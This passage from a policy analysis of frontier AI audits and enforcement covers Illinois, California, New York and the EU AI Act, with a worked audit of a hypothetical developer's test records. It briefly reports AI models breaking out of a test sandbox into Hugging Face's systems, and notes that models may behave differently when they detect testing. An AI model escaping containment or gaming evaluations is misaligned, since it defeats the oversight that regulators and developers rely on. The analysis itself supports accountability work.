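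The text of the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer has a procedure for identifying critical safety incidents, since the framework must describe one, but would not have to check whether the developer reported an incident within 72 hours. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly than the text does, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

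The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not mention access to the model or to staff. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and by restricting copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

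The statute lets the developer redact even the copy that officials request, although the National Law Review says that the state receives full reports. If the state does have an unredacted report, a separate clause exempts it from public-records requests. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit.

The law also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, because the 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report. The first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. The Illinois framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so these reports will cover little time under it. However, an auditor could look back at how the developer followed the framework it published for California.

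### California's auditors and verifiers

California has regulated auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two laws, both of which rely on the state's Government Operations Agency.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" must first register. These audits check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must describe its methods and any qualifications it holds, but the law does not require an examination. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

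The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Its report must list what it could not examine, so readers would learn if a developer had withheld logs. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's standards.

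The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only during the audit, so they can apply for one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking a job there for a year afterward.

SB 813 covers a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have set up a commission to publish minimum and more advanced safety standards for audits. The final law gives the agency a smaller job and requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

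A careful developer may still want an audit under SB 813 as partial protection against lawsuits, especially if its insurer asks for one. Under the bill, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

### Evaluations by the Commission and New York

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to judge compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

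The Commission may demand access through the model's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Evaluators learn fairly little about a model's behaviour from source code, the program used to train and run it. They learn more from the weights or from a version without safeguards. The broad wording could cover both, but a developer could dispute that. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for refusing access at 3 per cent of turnover, not the 1 per cent Christoph gives.

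The scientific panel supports this work. The Commission sought 60 experts for it in 2025, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which is a recognised reason to open an evaluation. Panel members can also carry out the evaluation, so the same people may raise an alert and later test whether it was justified.

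The European Commission can request information from an AI developer and test its model, but Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does not let officials enter the developer's offices, for example to examine test logs unannounced. The Commission does have that power over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

New York launched an evaluation programme on 10 November 2026, the day its registration portal opened. The Paypers reports that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, with $55 million in donations and capital. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a public-private partnership. The centre can study only what companies make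 public.

That restriction excludes models that companies use only internally, including the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Even with a public model, the centre may have to test as an ordinary customer. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service can discourage this kind of testing, because a tester who tries to make a model misbehave risks losing their account. DIGIT could help by asking registered developers to exempt the centre from those terms.

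The centre's larger contribution may be training the people any state will need if it wants competent auditors. SUNY, the state university system, said in January that it would help create tools, standards and a supply of skilled staff. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* lists recruiting faculty among its priorities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

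An embedded evaluator could watch a decision as staff make it, which an annual auditor can't do. If Tarnwell's testers dropped an inconvenient result, an embedded evaluator might hear of it before the launch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each may stay, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Those inspectors work for the state and have legal powers, whereas an AI company's embedded evaluators would depend on the company for their access, much as METR and Redwood did when they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards.

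Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Meta signed it despite having refused to sign the EU's Code, which carries more legal weight.

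A company could make either promise enforceable by writing it into its safety framework, which California requires large developers to follow, as New York will from 2027. If Anthropic's framework said that embedded evaluators would see every test result before a release, withholding one would violate state law. The company could later remove the promise, as it can any other part of its framework.

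### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit makes a developer more likely to comply only if the auditor is independent, understands the work, sees the evidence and can expect someone to act on the findings. Illinois addresses independence by banning financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Because there are so few developers to audit, an auditor might have only two as clients and could lose half its income from these audits by angering one.

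The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Plants in the comparison group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For 233 randomly selected plants, the researchers changed the rules:

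- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeated measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many auditors had written down readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

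Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Repeated measurements would also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can take a second reading from a chimney, but a second auditor who reads a developer's files has to make a judgement and may disagree with the first in good faith. Their disagreement would still be informative if one had missed a document that the other found.

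Illinois could adopt the payment rule fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, and an amendment could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditor. Random selection would achieve less if only two or three firms qualify, but it would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor that wrote a critical report.

Regular changes of auditor may help too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and also when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Factories may have improved between visits, so the finding on repeat visits is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Neither Illinois nor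 California requires developers to change auditors after a set number of years.

### Who is qualified

Illinois requires auditors only to have experience of working with frontier-safety experts, so an accounting firm that once hired a suitable consultant could argue that it qualifies. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. They founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in seeing a new profession established, but they describe the gap accurately.

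The large accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but would have to bring in people who understand frontier models. Specialist laboratories understand the models, but they mostly test models and rarely audit companies. Malackowski and Malackowski also think the law forbids many of these laboratories from acting as auditors, because they have research relationships with developers. But the statute bars only a "financial interest". A laboratory that gets free access to a model for a research paper may not have one. It is harder to show that a laboratory has no financial interest if it earns much of its income from testing for the same developer.

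A joint team could include accountants to trace decisions and engineers to read the test logs, but it would still have no settled standard to apply. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed mainly for financial statements. A missing invoice is clearly a fault in a financial audit, but two competent auditors of a safety framework can disagree about whether 200 test tasks were enough. California's law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

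Evaluation is also difficult because some models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. For now, auditors are better able to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised than to judge whether those tests were good.

### Auditing one release

Suppose Tarnwell promises in its framework to test the final version of every model on 200 hacking tasks. If the model solves 60 per cent or more of them, Tarnwell must add safeguards and have outsiders attack the safeguards for ten working days before launch. The head of safety must approve each release after seeing the results.

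In May 2028, Tarnwell releases a model. Its transparency report gives a score of 58.5 per cent, so the company adds no safeguards. In the autumn, an auditor has to decide whether Tarnwell followed its framework.

| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which promises applied in May? | A dated copy of the framework and its edit history | The 60 per cent threshold was in force |
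| Did Tarnwell test the model it released? | Digital fingerprints of the model files in the test log and the release system | The fingerprints differ, because engineers trained the model for nine more days after the test |
| Did the report include every test? | The log of all jobs run on the company's computers | The team ran the test three times, scoring 63, 61 and 58.5 per cent |
| What did the head of safety know? | The signed approval, the papers attached to it and messages from the days before | She saw only the last score |

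A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. The auditor can therefore use fingerprints to prove that Tarnwell did not test the final version, without understanding the model. Failing to test that version is a clear deviation from the framework, unless the framework allows a small amount of further training without a new test.

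The three scores are harder to judge because the framework doesn't say whether to use the average, the highest or the latest. Their average is 60.8 per cent, which is above the threshold. Tarnwell's engineers might say they fixed a fault in the test after the second run. The auditor should ask for the record of that fix and check its date. If there is no record, choosing the lowest score looks like a way to avoid the safeguards. If there is one, the parties still have a dispute about wording, as OpenAI and its critics did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

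The auditor needs the log of all jobs to find the unreported tests, and should extract it directly from the system because a copy prepared by the test team could leave runs out. The published score and the test team's summary wouldn't reveal these tests. Running the test again wouldn't either, though it might show that the model scores close to 60 per cent.

Illinois's access rules could hinder the audit. The auditor can probably demand the logs as necessary materials, but can interview the engineers only if Tarnwell cooperates. A strict ban on notes would also make it hard to compare fingerprints, which are usually 64 characters long and can't be compared reliably from memory. The Illinois report would be more useful if it also had to list gaps in access, as California requires.

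The small number of releases helps the auditor. Tarnwell launches perhaps four models a year, so the auditor can examine every one. Checking only a sample is much less reliable when violations are rare. If a company made 40 releases in a year and skipped its tests for two of them, an auditor who examined ten at random would miss both with a probability of

(30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56

The auditor would therefore give the company a clean report more than half the time. An auditor could face this problem with a developer that updates its models every week, and should then examine every major release and sample the rest.

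### What happens after a bad report

If the auditor finds that Tarnwell broke its framework, the Illinois Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. But the redactions may hide details officials need to decide whether to sue. Tarnwell does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with large online platforms. A platform that gets a less than fully positive audit has one month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify why it won't and say what it will do instead.

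Research on workplaces suggests that checks can reduce harm when officials have the power to act. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

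These inspectors could impose fines and order repairs, so the study measures the combined effect of a visit and the threat of punishment. They also knew what to look for, such as an unguarded machine. An inspector at an AI company would have a less clear idea of what to check. Still, the result weakens the common objection that outside checks necessarily hurt a business, at least when the hazards are well understood.

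More frequent inspections don't always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been concentrating on plants they suspected of extreme pollution, and the random visits found fewer of those. The paper estimates that an inspection the regulator chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

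Because there are only a handful of large developers, Illinois can audit all of them every year instead of selecting some. Officials must still decide which findings to pursue, and for that they need to read the parts of the report that a developer would rather redact. An amendment giving the Agency and the Attorney General the full report in confidence would be a small change, since the law already exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests.

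Audits may also influence developers before the first one takes place. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems early. A company that tried this with Tarnwell's May release would learn that it needs to record why it repeated a test, and its engineers could start doing so the same week.

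## Penalties and escalation against firms that resist

A trial audit helps a company that wants to comply. Other companies will understand a duty, have the staff to meet it and still break it, because they expect to earn more that way. The inequality in the first section follows the economist Gary Becker's account of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Turned round, and without the other losses, R, it means that a company that cares only about money complies when

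p × F > B

where p is the chance of paying the penalty, F is its size and B is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer called Marlock has a turnover of 40 billion a year, and treat euros and dollars as equal for simplicity. Marlock has to assess the systemic risks of a new model before launching it. The assessment would take six weeks, and launching without it would earn the company an extra 200 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover comes to 1.2 billion, so the breach stops paying once the chance of that fine passes

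200 million ÷ 1.2 billion = 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

But Marlock may not expect the maximum fine. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Christoph puts 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The total was therefore less than 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, although the law allows up to 10 per cent. At 0.3 per cent Marlock would pay 120 million, and it would profit from skipping the assessment even if it were certain to be fined.

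California's cap is far too low for this case. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would take back only half a per cent of Marlock's gain, so the Attorney General would have to prove about 200 violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If Marlock promised 40 tests in its framework and ran none, a court could find one violation or 40. Courts have counted very large numbers of violations under California's consumer laws. In 2020, a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. But Johnson & Johnson had distributed huge numbers of brochures, while an AI developer publishes only a few documents a year.

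Becker's formula suggests that the state could save money by inspecting rarely and setting enormous fines, but this leads to a problem that the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap in 1981. If the chance of a fine were only 1 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 20 billion to deter Marlock. That is half its turnover, and paying it could ruin employees and customers who had no part in the decision. Research on ordinary crime also suggests that a greater chance of being caught deters people more reliably than a harsher sentence does. A regulator with a low cap and little access to records would probably achieve more by raising p than by seeking larger fines.

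### Costs other than the fine

The simple form of Becker's formula leaves out several things that could hurt Marlock more. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The Commission can have a model taken off the EU market. If EU customers provide a fifth of Marlock's turnover, they bring in about 22 million a day, and ten days without them would cost the company more revenue than it gained from the early launch. Marlock would lose less profit than revenue, since some of its costs would stop too, but its customers might switch to a competitor permanently.

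Banks and government departments may refuse to buy from a supplier that has broken safety law. The lost sales are hard to estimate in advance, and bad publicity does not always cost a developer money. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen suggested that the industry's warnings about its own products could be part of its marketing, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company that sells hacking tools to defenders might win customers after its model breaks into a system.

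### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different way to use penalties, picturing enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, where most cases should end. If the firm keeps resisting, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. The regulator moves back down when the firm cooperates.

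Persuasion comes first because it is cheap and because punishing cooperative firms carries the danger that Kagan and Scholz saw. The most severe sanctions still matter in every case, because a manager listens more carefully to advice from someone who could close the business.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew on game theory, especially work by John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or not. A small example shows the logic. Suppose a firm earns 10 million a year when it complies and the regulator treats it leniently. It earns 13 million in a year when it cheats unnoticed, and 8 million a year once the regulator has noticed and become strict. Let d be what the firm thinks a dollar earned next year is worth today. If the regulator notices after one year and stays strict, cheating earns 3 million extra once and loses 2 million in every later year. Complying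 pays if

d ≥ (13 − 10) ÷ (13 − 8) = 0.6

If the regulator needs two years to notice, the firm collects the extra 3 million twice. The condition becomes d² ≥ 0.6, so d must be at least 0.77. A slow regulator can therefore rely only on patient firms to cooperate.

The strategy works only if most firms respond to persuasion and the regulator can tell whether they have. Both sides must also expect to deal with each other again, and firms must believe that the regulator would use its top sanction.

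### The EU's ladder

The AI Act comes closest to such a pyramid. Christoph describes its powers over general-purpose models as graduated.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | None |
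| Request for measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply or reduce a risk; in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

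A provider can also avoid further escalation by settling. Before the Commission requests measures, it can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Marlock might promise to finish the missing assessment and keep the model away from certain customers until then. The Commission would get a result within weeks, but Marlock would keep most of the 200 million. If the regulator settled every case this way, firms would learn to break the rule first and negotiate later. Binding commitments are therefore better suited to honest disputes about a rule's wording than to calculated breaches.

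The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic another set of questions about AI incidents on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen revealed the questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said that the first actions are always requests for information, but that the Commission could also open investigations. According to Uuk's summary, campaigners and researchers demanded in an open letter to EU leaders that the Commission follow its requests with the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market.

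The Commission has also used other laws against AI companies. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after X's Grok tool produced sexualised images of people, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover. That day the Commission sent questions about "nudification" apps to Google, Apple and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It seems to prefer starting with questions even when a rule is simple and the possible fine is large.

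### Whether AI developers fit the theory

Persuasion works on some developers. In May 2026, before the Commission could compel anyone, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Anthropic had by then held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access. Anthropic agreed in June, The Next Web reports. The Commission was then less than two months from gaining its powers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the arguments or the approaching deadline changed the company's mind. An invitation alone was not enough for the 30 or more firms that avoided the informal dialogues.

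Judging a firm's response is much harder. An inspector who orders a factory to put a guard on a saw can come back a month later and check. An AI developer that promises to monitor its agents better can send a convincing document, but officials would need logs, tests and staff interviews to learn whether anything had changed. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, ECO reports. Such a firm can cooperate sincerely and still mislead the regulator. Escalating would punish it for ignorance, but holding back would let a dishonest firm claim the same ignorance.

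Better access to models would help. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced ones itself, and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

Developers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly. A large developer must report to New York every quarter and to Illinois every year, and the same few officials will look at each new model. But repetition restrains a company only if it cares enough about later rounds. A developer whose managers think the next two years will decide who leads the industry may put a low value on good relations in year three, like a firm with a low d in the example. AWP quotes Virkkunen as seeing a clear danger that competitive pressure leads companies to release products without enough testing.

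The most severe sanction, withdrawing a model from the EU, raises the most doubt. It would hurt the European companies that build products on the model, and they would complain to the Commission. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies. The United States may retaliate too. After the July fine on Google, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

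In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024. The case shows that a restriction can change a developer's behaviour much sooner than a fine. But Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market and ChatGPT was a few months old, so the order would be harder to repeat across the whole EU with a product that hospitals and banks depend on.

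In the United States, the state frontier AI laws rely on fines, and stronger federal sanctions exist only in bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government ask a federal court to block a dangerous release. But Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, a sign that he would not sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials who want a stronger threat could turn to the companies that supply a developer's computing power.

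### The compliance trap

Christine Parker found a political weakness in responsive regulation when she studied how Australia's competition authority pursued companies that fixed prices. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), she argued that escalation depends on a moral message as well as financial penalties. The regulator tells a firm that it has done wrong and hopes the firm will accept this and reform. But many Australian businesspeople did not regard price-fixing as a serious wrong, and politicians gave the authority little support when it treated price-fixing as one. Firms that felt unfairly branded as criminals then worked to weaken the regulator.

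Firms conclude that the law is unimportant if a regulator is lenient, but a regulator that gets tough without political backing provokes a campaign against itself and may lose its powers.

AI regulators could easily fall into this trap. Before any enforcement began, Meta publicly told the EU that its approach was wrong. WLRN reports that Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If the Commission punishes a developer for neglecting systemic risk, the developer can therefore tell its staff and customers that the offence is imaginary, and ask Washington for help instead of fixing its procedures.

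Political opinion on AI is less one-sided than that. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, so they would look inconsistent if they dismissed a safety rule as pointless. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. Some of the harshest criticism of OpenAI came from attorneys general in Trump's party. The danger of the trap probably depends on which duty a firm breaks. Few people would defend a company that hid a break-in, but many might sympathise with one that filled in a training-data template badly.

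### Evidence on escalating penalties and publicity

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, tests escalation on a large scale by studying how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces air pollution rules. A plant with repeated or serious violations can become a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and much higher fines until it resolves its violations. The threat of that status gives plants a reason to fix small problems early.

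The researchers modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, and fitted the model to records of inspections, violations, fines and investments. They calculated that pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if the agency ignored each plant's history but collected the same total in fines, because it would spread the fines over firms that would have repaired their equipment anyway instead of reserving them for firms that resist.

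The 164 per cent figure comes from a model, not from an experiment in which the agency abandoned escalation. The agency also monitors thousands of plants and can compare them, while a frontier AI regulator has a handful of firms and may see one violation in a year. That regulator could still escalate after a breach by checking the firm more often and raising its fines. New York's penalty triples to $3 million for a later violation, but that is only 1.5 per cent of what Marlock gains from skipping one assessment. California's cap does not rise for repeat violations.

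Publicity may be a cheaper tool. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied the US workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which from 2009 issued a press release when the penalties from an inspection passed a cut-off, usually $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off had committed much the same violations, so Johnson could treat the press releases as almost randomly assigned. After a release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

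Most of that gain came from firms that the press release did not name. Their managers seem to have feared trouble from their own workers if a release named their firm too. AI developers may respond similarly, since they compete for the same few researchers and follow each other's troubles closely.

A press release would add less in AI, though, because newspapers around the world already cover the leading developers, whereas few people outside the district would have heard of an Ohio factory's unsafe ladder without the agency. An official finding about a lesser-known firm would be more informative. If the Commission named the companies that missed the deadline for answering its August requests, their customers could ask them why, and similar companies would learn that the Commission was serious. It should wait for the deadline, because naming a firm that has only received a question would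 punish it before anyone had found a breach.

### How long the first fines took

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over AI models for four months without fining anyone. Experience with earlier EU laws suggests that this is very weak evidence of whether it will.

| Law | Duties began | Early large fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | Google, €50 million, January 2019 (France) | 8 months |
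| | | Amazon, €746 million, July 2021 (Luxembourg) | 38 months |
| | | Meta, €1.2 billion, May 2023 (Ireland) | 60 months |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023, for the largest platforms | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |

If the Commission matched the fastest of these times, counting from 2 August 2026, it would issue the first AI Act fine in April 2027. At the pace of the Digital Markets Act, the fine would come in September 2027, and at the pace of the Digital Services Act, in November 2028. Many of the models that the Commission asked about in August will be obsolete by then.

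The data protection cases took so long partly because national authorities handle them. The country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads the case, so Ireland had to deal with most of the large American firms. France could act quickly against Google because the company's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. The Commission alone will enforce the AI Act's rules for models, and Christoph expects this to avoid the fragmentation that slowed data protection cases.

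Central enforcement has not guaranteed speed either. The Commission, which also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, opened its case against X within four months of the duties starting, then took almost two years to impose a fine. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered because platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission was asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. That seems plausible, but he gives no figures to support it.

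Delay weakens deterrence, an effect the simplest form of the formula leaves out. If Marlock gains 200 million this year and expects a fine in three years, it can invest the money in the meantime, or use its head start to grow so large that the fine no longer matters. A fine also comes too late to change the launch that caused it. For a calculated breach, a quick order to finish the assessment or restrict the model would remove more of the gain than a larger fine after a long case.

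Large fines can still change a firm's conduct once regulators impose them. In September, about two months after the Commission fined it, Google stopped giving its other services preferential treatment in search results, according to etailment.

### Investigations in the United States

American officials responded to the Hugging Face attack faster than the Commission did, but mostly under laws written for other purposes. On 3 August, before the AI Office had sent its first request, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman at OpenAI that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. All 15 are Republicans, and none of their states has passed a law like those in California, New York and Illinois. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska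 among the states, but the letter has the name of Arkansas's attorney general.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and any complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that the company protect whistleblowers. Because their letter was not a court order, OpenAI could decline parts of it without paying a fine. But if the company deleted records after receiving the letter and a lawsuit followed, a judge could penalise it for destroying evidence. The letter therefore took the states very little effort and made it riskier for OpenAI to conceal anything.

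Their last demand was harder to justify. They told OpenAI to stop all internal tests in which its models attempt advanced hacking until it can show that it runs them under control. OpenAI ran its July test badly, but developers also use such tests to find out what a model can do before customers get it, and both the EU Code and the state laws expect developers to assess such risks. A long halt would leave OpenAI and its regulators knowing less about the next model. They would have addressed the danger more precisely by ordering OpenAI to fix the sandbox first and have an outsider confirm the repair.

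California's investigation has a firmer legal basis than the other states' investigations because its Attorney General can use SB 53 as well as general consumer law. But Cal OES has already said that the attack did not have to be reported, which is an obstacle the other states do not face. The Attorney General could instead examine whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework during the test.

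The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The agency can demand documents from the whole industry, which would be difficult for a single state. But its main legal power covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would have to show that a developer misled or injured consumers, and poor safety work alone may not meet that test.

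New York's new AI enforcement unit, ASSET, will enforce the RAISE Act and lend technical experts to the Attorney General's other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit can also draw on laws about data security, fraud and hacking. The hacking laws would be awkward to use in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because they generally require someone to have broken in intentionally. In that case, OpenAI's models broke in while the company believed they were confined to a sandbox.

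States have sued AI companies without AI-specific laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) adds that a few states have filed or are considering cases about AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, and some of them campaigned on AI safety.

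These cases could cost developers more than the frontier laws would, because consumer law lets a state count thousands of violations, as happened in the case against Johnson & Johnson. But they target safety less precisely, because a developer that loses a deceptive advertising case may respond by promising less in public without changing how it builds its models.

### Penalties by the day

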